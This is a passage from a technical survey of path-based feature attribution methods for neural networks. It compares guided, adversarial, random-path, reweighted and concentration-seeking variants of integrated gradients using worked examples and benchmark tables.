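3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, until the total distance left to the input has shrunk by 1/T of the original distance. If the selected pixels arrive before that, take the next 10%, using the same gradient.
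4. Credit each pixel that moved with its movement times its partial derivative.

In the three-feature example, the partial derivatives at the baseline are 1, 0 and 0. The rule moves x₂ and x₃ together while x₁ is still 0, so both receive an attribution of 0. It then moves x₁, which receives an attribution of 1. The scores are 1, 0 and 0, and ℓ reaches its minimum.

The straight line's 5 and −5 may not have been noise, though. Resetting x₂ alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −9, and resetting x₃ alone raises it to 11. The Shapley value also gives 1, 5 and −5. Attributions of zero to x₂ and x₃ would mislead someone who wants to know which features the output is sensitive to.

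The running example, f = x₁²·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 2), shows another gap in the argument. Neither partial derivative is ever negative there, so ℓ equals 2 on every monotone path, and minimising ℓ gives no reason to prefer one path over another. The greedy rule still moves x₂ first, because although the partial derivatives tie at the baseline, x₂ has the smaller one as soon as both features have left it. The scores are then 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, instead of 4/3 and 2/3.

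A path like this can stray far from the straight line and pass through very unusual images. To limit that, Kapishnikov and colleagues divide the straight line into K + 1 equal segments and apply the rule to each segment separately, so the path must pass through K anchor points on the line. In the running example, one anchor point at (0.5, 1) gives scores of 1.75 and 0.25, and 20 anchor points give about 1.38 and 0.62. As K grows, the scores approach those of the straight line.

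The method satisfies completeness and gives unused features an attribution of 0. It also preserves symmetry, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal partial derivatives and so move together. It does not satisfy additivity, and methods whose path depends on the model generally don't.

### How well the guided path did

Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps and two main measures. The first is the probability that a random pixel inside a hand-marked region outscores a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is similar to the insertion test and is based on the model's confidence. The ImageNet figures here are for an Inception network. Open Images is another photograph collection, and the retina model detects diabetic eye disease.

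| Path | ImageNet, marked regions | Open Images, marked regions | Retina, marked regions | ImageNet, confidence | Open Images, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Blur | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Guided, no anchor points | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 20 anchor points | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.701 |
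| Guided, 40 anchor points | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.551 | 0.734 |

On photographs, the free path agrees best of the paths with the marked regions, but anchoring it improves the confidence measure. On the retina images, the free path does worse than a plain edge detector (0.643). Only 165 of those images were used, but a drop from 0.833 to 0.619 is unlikely to be due to chance. The authors suggest 20 anchor points as a default. Grad-CAM, which reads a coarse map from inside the network and follows no path, scored higher than every path in the table on both ImageNet measures, with 0.761 and 0.739.

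They also tested loops, which start and end at the same image. They defined the correct attribution for a loop as the average over all possible loops, which is zero for every pixel because each loop cancels with its reverse. They built 10,000 loops through random intermediate points and computed the attribution of each segment. The guided path's squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than the straight line's on three networks. This supports the claim about noise if one accepts an average over all paths as the truth, but then one might as well use an average for the attribution itself.

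### Following steep gradients from the input

Other methods choose steep gradients instead of avoiding them. At (0.5, 1) in the running example, the gradient is (2·0.5·1, 0.5²) = (1, 0.25), so the small-gradient rule moves x₂ and a steep-gradient rule moves x₁. If each rule then continues to the input, the small-gradient rule credits 0.25 to x₂ and 1.5 to x₁, while the steep-gradient rule credits 0.75 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The steep-gradient rule gives less credit to x₁, the steeper feature, because the two features reinforce each other and whichever moves last gets more credit.

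The published steep-gradient methods avoid this because they start at the input and work downwards. At (1, 2) the gradient is (4, 1), so following the steepest descent mainly lowers x₁. The output approaches 0 near (0, 1.87), with about 1.94 of the credit on x₁ and 0.06 on x₂. The guided path gives almost the same split. Removing the steepest feature first from the input is roughly the reverse of adding it last from the baseline, so the two families give more similar results than their rules suggest. A more important difference is that a descent path ends wherever the gradient takes it, rather than at a baseline someone chose.

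Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, objected to the need for a reference input. Their method uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's answer. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the method picks several other classes at random. For each class, it follows the steepest descent from the input until the model predicts that class or a step limit is reached, adding up credit along the way. It then averages the scores over the classes.

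The main advantage is that nobody has to choose a black or blurred image as the baseline. But the attribution depends on which classes the method samples and on the step limit. *ABE* (2025) objects that steering only towards chosen classes restricts the search and misses how features respond to other changes. The endpoint can also be hard to interpret because an adversarial example often looks just like the original, so the attribution explains a change of label that a person can't see in the image.

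### A path towards another class

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, let a real example of another class steer the path. Their method, Integrated Gradient on Iterative Gradient Path, takes such an example as a reference xʳ and compares it with the input inside the network, using the activity r of the second-to-last layer. Starting at the input x, it builds up a change δ by repeating

δ ← δ − η · g/‖g‖, where g = ∇ ‖r(x + δ) − r(xʳ)‖

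Here η is the step size. Each step changes the pixels that most quickly bring the input closer to the reference in the network's internal representation. The last point, x + δ, is the baseline. The attribution multiplies each step's pixel changes by the gradient of the original class's output. A pixel gets a large score only if it matters both for leaving the original class and for approaching the reference.

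Zhuo and Ge illustrate the difference with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₂ gets no credit. Their path ends at (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. But after lowering x₁ to 2, the descent has to follow the kink where x₁ = x₂ − 1. The path integral is undefined there, so the division of credit between the features depends on the individual steps taken.

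On ImageNet with Inception-v3, the method agreed much better with marked regions than the guided path or the straight line did (0.805 against 0.599 and 0.536). It also had a higher insertion score (0.656 against 0.545 and 0.476) and a lower deletion score, which is better (0.115 against 0.212 and 0.205). On the task of classifying questions by answer type, the three methods had nearly equal insertion scores (0.942, 0.938 and 0.937).

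These comparisons change the path and the baseline together. Zhuo and Ge separated the two on maps of defects on silicon wafers:

| Path | Baseline | Marked regions | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Endpoint of the new path | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided | Endpoint of the new path | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| New path | Endpoint of the new path | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

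The ImageNet results are weak evidence about the path alone, because almost all of the improvement on marked regions comes from the baseline. The straight line to the same endpoint scores 0.845, and the new path adds 0.004. The path matters more for insertion, where it adds 0.056.

Reference examples from classes similar to the input's give more concentrated scores that can miss parts of the object, while those from unrelated classes give scores that cover more of it but are noisier. Zhuo and Ge average over about ten references.

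### Random steps that lower the confidence

In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a baseline nor a reference class. At each step, it assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel at random and evaluates the model twice, once with a small shift in that direction and once with the opposite shift. It then moves in whichever direction lowers confidence in the predicted class. The path ends when confidence drops below 1%. Because the path is random, the authors average the scores over seven paths.

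Every pixel moves by the same amount in a given step, so the movement doesn't single out any features. Instead, the method takes the scores from the gradient at each point, rescaled so that its entries add up to the drop in confidence. With the gradient (1, 0.25) from the running example, x₁ gets 80% of the drop and x₂ gets 20%, whichever way they moved.

This makes the scores complete, but they are no longer a path integral, since a pixel's score doesn't depend on how that pixel moves. The rescaling can also magnify the kind of noise these methods were meant to reduce. At the input of the three-feature example, the gradient is (1, 10, −10), which sums to only 1, so a drop of 0.1 would give the features credits of 0.1, 1 and −1.

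Henry and colleagues measured the area under a confidence curve on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | MobileNetV2 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Guided | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Iterative Gradient Path | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |
| Self-Guided | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The Self-Guided method leads on the first three networks by 0.01 to 0.04, and the straight line leads on the fourth. In 94% of lung scans, the straight line's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area that radiologists had marked, compared with 58% for the Self-Guided method. On X-rays of luggage, the Self-Guided method did better, with 58% compared with 23% for the straight line.

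The results for the Iterative Gradient Path are hard to reconcile with those of Zhuo and Ge, who found that it led by a wide margin. Henry and colleagues found that it scored below the straight line on two of the three networks, and they left it out for the Vision Transformer because it gave no meaningful attributions there. They followed the original set-up, with random references and the second-to-last layer, though their confidence curve may differ in its details. The method's performance probably depends heavily on its settings.

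### Greedy PIG: fixing the top features and starting again

In *Greedy PIG* (PIG stands for path integrated gradients), Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) point to a different weakness of the straight line, which is that it handles overlapping features badly because it computes all the scores at once. Their method runs Integrated Gradients, fixes the highest-scoring features at their input values, and repeats the process on the remaining features.

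Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1, 1). Features 1 and 2 are redundant, because either one alone adds 1 to the output and the other then adds nothing. Integrating along the straight line gives each of them a score of 0.5 and feature 3 a score of 0.4, so the top two are features 1 and 2, which together produce an output of only 1. Greedy PIG fixes one of them first, say feature 1. In the second round feature 2 gets 0 and feature 3 gets 0.4, so the top two become features 1 and 3, with an output of 1.4.

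Greedy PIG keeps each feature's score from the round that selected it. Here the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.4, so they don't satisfy completeness. The method is better understood as a way to rank features than as a way to divide up the output. This fits the stated aim of Axiotis and colleagues, which is to find a small set of features that preserves the prediction. The method isn't suited to sharing credit equally among redundant features.

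They tested it on 1,466 ImageNet images with MobileNetV2, adding features to a grey image in order of score. The area under the confidence curve was 0.8486 for their method, compared with 0.2639 for the straight line, 0.2623 for the guided path and 0.1903 for the blur path.

That gap is very large, but the test favours the method because it measures what the method searches for, a short list of features that quickly raises the model's confidence. The features were single colour channels of single pixels, about 150,000 per image, and a search over that many can find scattered dots that raise the confidence without showing the object. A second test is less prone to this problem. The authors placed four photographs in a grid and checked whether most of the top 15,000 features for a class fell on the right photograph. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and the straight-line path in 66%, though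 there were only 25 grids.

### Where the model's reasons are supposed to lie

The guided rule relies on irrelevant pixels having small gradients at some point along the path, when they can change without receiving much credit. It leaves the important pixels until last, so their credit reflects what they add to an otherwise complete picture. Near the end of the path, the background is finished while the object is still partly dark, and few training images look like that. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* lists a later variant that combines the guided rule with a generative model to keep the images realistic.

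The descent methods assume that the changes that destroy a prediction fastest near the input show what the prediction was based on. This seems sensible for explaining why the model predicted one class over another. It is less convincing if the fastest route is an adversarial pattern, because the scores then describe a weakness of the model more than what its predictions normally depend on. Greedy PIG assumes that a few features are enough, and that a feature deserves no credit if it adds nothing to those already chosen.

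Ranking features by the size of their partial derivatives also makes the scores depend on units. If we measure x₂ in the running example in units eight times as large, its partial derivative becomes eight times as large. The guided path then moves x₁ first, and the scores change from (2, 0) to (0, 2) for the same model and input. As with serial cost sharing, this is a serious problem for tabular data but hardly matters for images. Descent paths have the same problem, but Greedy PIG does not, because it ranks features by their Integrated Gradients scores.

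The guided scores can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs, even for a smooth model. For f = x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, the input (1, 1) gives each feature 0.5. At (1, 1.01), x₂ becomes slightly larger than x₁ along the path, so x₂ has the smaller partial derivative and moves all the way to its final value first. Feature 1 then gets 1.01 and feature 2 gets 0, while the straight line gives both features 0.505. With 20 anchor points, the guided scores are 0.53 and 0.48. This improvement is a stronger reason to use anchor points than any of the benchmark results.

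The methods also differ in cost. In this table, m is the number of steps along one path.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | What can run in parallel for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, Blur | m | All steps |
| Guided | m | Nothing |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | At least one per step, up to m steps per class | Different classes |
| Iterative Gradient Path | 2m per reference, about 10 references | Different references |
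| Self-Guided | One per step, plus two forward passes, on 7 paths | Different paths |
| Greedy PIG | m per round | Steps within a round |

Zhuo and Ge use 500 steps on ImageNet, so ten references require about 10,000 gradient evaluations per image. They report that their method takes 10 to 20 times as long as the straight line and about three times as long as the guided path. Axiotis and colleagues gave the straight line and Greedy PIG 2,000 steps each, with Greedy PIG's split into 100 rounds of 20, so extra gradients don't explain their result. Zhuo and Ge's closest equivalent to this comparison uses a set of straight lines from examples of other classes, which were sampled in the same way as their references. This set scored 0.666 on ImageNet's marked regions, about halfway between the single straight line from black and their own method.

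## 2020 to 2026: Averaging over paths or reweighting a single path

Some researchers average attributions over many paths instead of choosing one new path. Others keep the straight line and change how much weight they give each part of it, or how they divide each step's change in output among the features.

### Many orders against one straight line

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares the straight line with the Shapley value's average over all orders. It proves that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of single-feature functions and products of two features. For such products, the attributions from an order and its reverse differ from the straight line's by equal and opposite amounts, so these differences cancel in the average. The running example, f = x₁²·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 2), isn't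 of this form, and the two methods disagree on it.

Their experiment had two features and 600 training points in two clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the features tended to rise together. The model was a collection of decision trees, whose output is flat except for jumps where a feature crosses a threshold. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) had already extended the straight-line method to such models. It credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses, and splits the credit by Shapley value if the line crosses several thresholds at once. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik all helped develop that method, so they weren't neutral judges.

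Ward and colleagues explained 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 training points as baselines, and both the Shapley value and the straight-line method gave the two features nearly equal credit. They then retrained the model with extra points scattered over the wider region. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value gave feature 1 more than twice the credit of feature 2 at some inputs, and with 200, up to six times as much. The straight-line scores changed far less. They attribute the difference to the corners near (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the one-at-a-time paths pass and the model had little training data.

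But the Shapley scores may have been moving towards the right answer. The formula that generated the classes gives class 2 a probability of almost 0 at (0, 1) and almost 1 at (1, 0). Under these true probabilities, both orders from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give feature 1 all the credit, while the straight line gives each feature about half. The model learned this real asymmetry from the extra points, but the straight line doesn't pass through the corners where it appears. Whether avoiding those corners is an advantage depends on whether inputs there matter. Ward and colleagues recommend Shapley values where switching one feature completely makes sense, and the straight line where nothing suggests a better path.

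### Random paths between the two extremes

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, average over random monotone paths. Their method, stick-breaking path integration, treats each feature's journey from baseline to input as a stick of length 1. To draw a path, it does the following for each feature separately:

1. Break off a random fraction of the stick, then a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The fractions come from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + α).
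2. Give each piece a random time between 0 and 1.
3. Move the feature by the length of each piece when that piece's time comes.

If Fᵢ(t) is the total length of the pieces whose times have passed by t, the path is γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + Fᵢ(t)·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The attribution is the average of the path integrals.

α controls how far the paths stray from the straight line. As α grows, the pieces become tiny and every path approaches that line. As α approaches 0, one piece takes up nearly the whole stick, so each feature switches at a single random time and the average becomes the Shapley value. In the running example, the expected credit to x₁ is 4/3 − 1/(3(α + 1)), which rises from 1 at α = 0 towards 4/3. It is already 1.30 at α = 10, the value that did best on the insertion and deletion tests.

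Jeon and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FullGrad is a gradient method that follows no path.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | Inception-v3, insertion | ResNet-18, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | Inception-v3, deletion | ResNet-18, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.038 |
| Guided | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
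| FullGrad | 0.415 | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.131 |
| Stick-breaking | 0.443 | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.018 |

They also removed the highest-scoring 10% of pixels from every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and retrained a network on the altered images. Accuracy fell to 31.0% with the stick-breaking scores, compared with 39.7% for the straight line and 38.9% for the guided path. Lower accuracy means that the removed pixels were more important to the network.

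The gains are large even though the method's average path is the straight line. Halfway along a path with α = 10, each pixel is on average 50% of the way to its final value, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and varies independently of its neighbours. The model therefore receives many faded copies of the photograph, each with different random noise. Much of the improvement probably comes from averaging gradients over that noise, rather than from varying the order in which pixels change.

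The number of paths needed depends on how much their attributions vary, since the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If random orders give x₁ either 0 or 2, as in the running example, the average of 30 orders has a typical error of 0.18. The published code for stick-breaking uses 30 paths of 30 steps by default, or 900 gradient evaluations per image. Because the paths don't depend on the model, the evaluations can all run in parallel and the method is additive.

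### When the paths disagree

An average over paths can be far from the attributions on every individual path. In the running example, the two orders give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The additive function x₁ + x₂/2 also gets (1, 1) at the same input, but on every path. Someone who sees only the averages can't tell the two functions apart.

Once the separate paths have been computed, reporting how much the scores vary across them takes almost no extra computation. Over the two orders, each feature's score has a standard deviation of 1 for x₁²·x₂ and 0 for the additive function. Jeon and colleagues similarly provide a second heat map, which shows the probability that a pixel's score on a random path exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the top 5% of the average scores and assume that each pixel's scores are normally distributed.

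This map is less informative than a plain map of the standard deviations, because a pixel whose average equals the threshold gets a probability of ½ whether or not its paths agree. The normal curve can also be a poor fit. If half the orders give a score of 0 and half give 2, the curve puts the probability of exceeding a threshold of 1.5 at 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Reporting the spread answers the objection if researchers also state which paths they used. A large α brings every path close to the straight line, so the spread can be small even when changing features one at a time in different orders would give different scores. The spread arises from interactions between features and isn't an error bar around a true score. More sampling estimates it better but doesn't make it smaller.

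Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, use random paths without averaging them. They sample random baselines for a language model's internal attention scores, which govern how much each word draws on the others. They compute a candidate attribution map from each baseline and select the most effective one. This keeps the variety of the paths but again requires a criterion for choosing a map.

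### Averaging over nearby references

Random paths between two fixed points still depend on the baseline. Expected Gradients, an earlier method, averages straight-line attributions over baselines drawn from the training data. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) draws baselines only from training images that the model treats similarly to the input.

They motivate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a zero baseline, the straight line gives features 1 and 2 scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Feature 2 therefore ranks higher at the first input and feature 1 at the second, even though the function is 3x₁ + x₂ at both, which makes feature 1 three times as important. A baseline just beside the input would give a ratio of 3 to 1 in both cases.

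However, both straight-line answers correctly account for the change from zero. If the baseline lies in the same linear piece as the input, the path gives no more information than the gradient, and the problem of flattened outputs returns. To avoid this, the method needs references that differ enough from the input.

To find the references, the researchers run the training images through the model and group the outputs into clusters, nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. They divide each cluster further and keep one representative image per subcluster, weighted by the subcluster's size. For a new input, the method finds the input's cluster, takes 20 representatives, and computes one gradient at a random point on the line from each representative to the input. The references are only loosely "local", because seven or nine clusters cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the points on each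 line are still blends of two photographs.

With about 20 gradient evaluations per method, the results on ImageNet were as follows:

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | ResNet-34, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Straight line from black | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
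| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

The local references beat random ones by 0.02 to 0.04 on insertion but barely at all on deletion, where the plain gradient had by far the best score on ResNet-34. Their clearer advantage is speed, since five local references did better than 20 random ones on a measure that combines both tests.

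### Sampling starting points on the line

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, also average over baselines, but they take all of them from the straight line itself. If the baseline is the point a fraction s of the way along, the attribution is the ordinary integral with everything before s left out. A gradient at position α therefore counts only when the starting point falls before α. Averaging over random starting points gives

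aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(α) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where G(α) is the probability that s is at most α. If the starting points are spread evenly, G(α) = α. Nobody has to sample anything, because one weighted pass along the line gives the same answer for the price of Integrated Gradients.

Completeness now means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled starting points. With even sampling, the scores in the running example are 1 and ½ instead of 4/3 and 2/3. These add up to 1.5, because the output at the input is 2 and its average along the line is 0.5.

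Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise and the path is sampled evenly, their weighting reduces the variance of the Integrated Gradients scores to one third. They confirm this by adding noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables. But for a linear function, the weighting also halves the scores. Halving the Integrated Gradients scores directly would reduce the variance to a quarter, so the weighting slightly increases the noise relative to the size of the scores.

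The weighting also favours the saturated end of the line. For f = (1 − e⁻⁵ˣ¹) + 0.5x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the unweighted attributions along the straight line are 0.99 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂. With the weighting and even sampling, they are 0.19 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking.

### Dividing each step by the squared gradients

Other methods leave the path alone and change how each step's credit is divided. Important Direction Gradient Integration, from Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, works with any path. Let g be the gradient at the start of a step, and d the change in output over the step. Feature i gets

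d · gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

The method replaces each step with a move along the gradient that produces the same change in output. The rationale is that only movement in the gradient's direction changes the output, while movement at right angles to it only adds credits that cancel in the total.

In Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, Myana and colleagues weight features by a softmax of their squared gradients instead of by the squares themselves. The softmax turns the squares into positive weights that add up to 1, so feature i gets the fraction exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ) of each step's change in output. These are the most even weights that still place a required amount on features with large squared gradients. As τ increases, the credit goes from being concentrated on the feature with the largest squared gradient to being spread evenly. They found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

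The table applies these rules to the straight line. The last column uses the earlier three-feature function, x₁ + 10x₁(x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1), where the effects of x₂ and x₃ cancel along the line.

| Rule | Scores for x₁²·x₂ | Scores for the three-feature function |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33, 0.67 | 1, 5, −5 |
| Path-Sampled, even sampling | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 3.33, −3.33 |
| Important Direction | 1.88, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.45, 0.45 |
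| Entropy-Regularized, τ = 3 | 1.64, 0.36 | 0.07, 0.46, 0.46 |

Dividing by squared gradients still leaves x₂ and x₃ with credit but removes the minus sign, so x₃ gets positive credit even though raising it lowers the output. Within a step, every feature's score has the same sign as the change in output, so these methods are unsuitable for separating evidence for a class from evidence against it.

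Neither rule is a path integral in the original sense, because a feature can get credit without changing. This helps with black pixels, which would otherwise always score 0 on a path from a black baseline. But both rules lose additivity even on a fixed path, and both depend on the features' units. The softmax weights are also never zero, so a feature the model doesn't use still gets some credit. For f = 3x₁ with an unused second feature and τ = 3, the scores after a move from 0 to 1 are 2.86 and 0.14.

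Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the Important Direction experiments on ten ImageNet classifiers, using the straight, blur and guided paths. They reproduced most of the original improvements, with exceptions on some models. They also found the method more sensitive to the number of steps than the methods it modifies, because moving along the gradient only approximates the output change when a step is large. Checking completeness doesn't expose this error, because each step's output change is divided in full among the features and the scores add up correctly however few steps there are.

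In another independent test, Myana and colleagues found that the Important Direction rule raised the straight line's insertion score on the image classifier ViT-Base from 0.535 to 0.692 and lowered its deletion score from 0.649 to 0.494. Their own softmax rule scored 0.693 and 0.490. Across all models and ranking tests, the softmax rule beat the strongest alternative by an average of only 0.44%.

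They report a much bigger gain in stability. When they changed the input slightly, the softmax scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. Part of this gain follows from the design, since their bound on the change in the weights shrinks as τ grows. As τ grows without bound, every pixel gets the same score, so the scores become perfectly stable but uninformative. τ therefore can't be chosen by stability alone. Both rules take about as long per step as Integrated Gradients.

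### A path of distributions

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, average over inputs at every point of the path. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution of random images and gradually narrows it around the actual image. For each colour channel of each pixel, the mean moves from 0 to the actual value while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25, in normalised units. The method tracks the model's average output over the distribution and credits each pixel with the changes in that average due to its own mean and standard deviation.

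Reveal-IG is designed to weaken "shadows", the effects that a small bump in a function has on the scores of inputs far beyond it. Integrated Gradients produces shadows when the bump lies on the straight line from the baseline to the input. In a test with two features, a bump moved in a circle around the baseline while the input stayed fixed, and the Integrated Gradients scores changed sharply as the bump crossed the line. Reveal-IG showed a weaker version of the same effect because its early distributions are wide and dilute the influence of any one bump.

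The scores are complete for the average output, not for the output on the image itself. If the running example started from means of 0 and ended with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would sum to 2.125 instead of 2. On 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks, Reveal-IG came first or second on every reported measure. Its lead was clearest on measures that use the sign of the scores, which the squared-gradient rules discard. It used 50 steps with 10 random images each, or 500 gradient evaluations per explanation.

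## 2024: Searching insertion and deletion paths for the most concentrated scores

Averaging over paths tends to even out the scores, since a feature that gets most of the credit on one path may get little on the next. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that attributions stay ambiguous until someone states which path is best, and they propose instead taking the path whose scores are the most unequal. Their method, Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP), looks for this path by searching over orders of switching pixels from the baseline to the image (insertion) or from the image to the baseline (deletion).

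### The concentration principle

Suppose there are d features, and the output changes by C between the baseline and the input. By completeness, the scores add up to C on every path, so their average is always C/d. The concentration principle selects the path with the largest variance across features:

Var(a) = (1/d) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − C/d)²

In the authors' example, three features share a total of 1. The principle ranks the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) above (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), because their variances are 0.069 and 0.002. Multiplying out the square gives

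Var(a) = (1/d) · Σᵢ aᵢ² − (C/d)²

The second term is the same for every path, so maximising the variance means maximising the sum of the squared scores, which is 0.54 in the first case and 0.34 in the second.

The argument for the principle is mostly that it makes heat maps easier to read. Zhang and colleagues observe that existing maps spread credit over nearly all the pixels, and they want high scores on a few indispensable ones, which makes the map sparse and, in their word, "aesthetic". Their conference slides call the principle a "heuristic searching target". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes it as giving attributions to the most salient features, but the formula has no measure of salience and rewards unequal scores regardless of which features score highest.

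Zhang and colleagues believe they are the first to look for an optimal path for the sake of clarity. Kapishnikov and colleagues had already set out to minimise the total credit along the path, counting negative credit as positive. The two goals can conflict badly, as an example below shows.

### A finite set of paths

Comparing all of the infinitely many paths is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues consider only manipulation paths. They divide the d features into n groups of s = d/n features each. The path moves the first group from its start values to its end values, then the second group, and so on, so each feature moves exactly once. The path runs from the baseline to the input for insertion and from the input to the baseline for deletion.

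The number of such paths is d!/(s!)ⁿ. There are d! orders of the features, but the order within a group doesn't matter, which removes a factor of s! for each of the n groups. With four features and two per step, there are 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 paths, one for each pair that can go first. With nine features and three per step, there are 1,680. Zhang and colleagues switch 3,584 pixels at a time on ImageNet photographs, so a 224-by-224-pixel photograph takes 14 steps, and the number of possible paths has more than 57,000 digits.

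If the group size s is 1, only one feature moves at a time, and with exact integration its attribution is the change in output when it switches. If s = d, the only possible path is the straight line of Integrated Gradients, on which all the features move together. For sizes in between, the features in each group get the attributions that Integrated Gradients would give them on a straight line from the start of their step to its end.

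This finite set can exclude the path whose scores have the largest variance. For f = 4x₁x₂(1 − x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), changing the features one at a time gives scores of (0, 0) in either order. A path that raises x₂ to 0.5, then x₁ to 1, then x₂ to 1 gives (1, −1), which has a larger variance. The restriction does more good than harm here, because few people would want those scores when the output is 0 at both ends.

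### From random motion to a greedy rule

Even with only fourteen steps, there are too many orders to try them all. Zhang and colleagues justify a shortcut by treating the attributions as random. Let u_k be the total credit after k features have switched. They assume that u follows Brownian motion, the standard model of a random walk in continuous time, if the final total is not fixed. Each attribution is then an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ. They reason that without knowledge of the model, no direction in input space is special, so a random step is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

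Fixing the total at C gives each attribution a mean of C/d and a variance of σ(1 − 1/d). Any two attributions have a covariance of −σ/d, so more credit for one feature means slightly less for each of the others. This covariance shrinks towards zero as d grows, and with 50,176 pixels the correlation between any two attributions is about −0.00002. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attributions as nearly independent and conclude that they can maximise each one separately. At every step, the search can switch the pixels that seem to raise the output most.

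They admit several weaknesses in this argument. The covariance matrix approaches that of independent variables entry by entry, but they could not find a matrix norm in which the difference disappears. Together, the tiny covariances make the sum of all the scores exactly C, with a variance of 0, whereas the sum of d independent scores would have a variance of dσ.

The approximation also drops a factor that depends on the last attribution, and is accurate only when that attribution is close to zero. Under the paper's assumption, the variance of the last attribution approaches σ instead of 0. The paper relies instead on the observation that the output has usually flattened out by the end of the path, so the last pixels receive small attributions.

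A more basic problem is that choices can affect one another even when the random draws are independent. In the running example, f = x₁²·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 2), whichever feature moves last gets a score of 2 and the other gets 0. Treating the scores as nearly independent leaves out these interactions, which are the only reason the path matters.

As evidence for the assumption, Zhang and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen path should on average change the output in a straight line from 0 to C, and that the curves for Integrated Gradients and two other methods look nearly straight. This is weak evidence because any distribution that treats all the features alike gives a straight line on average, whether or not it resembles Brownian motion. These methods also rank the pixels rather than shuffle them, so the theory for random paths doesn't obviously apply to their curves.

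Taken literally, the assumption implies that with 50,176 pixels, the variance across features would differ between random orders by only about 0.6%. Sampling orders and keeping the best one would therefore achieve almost nothing, so a search has to use information from the model.

### The search, step by step

The Salient Manipulation Path gets that information from gradients. In the insertion direction, it repeats these steps until every feature has switched:

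1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
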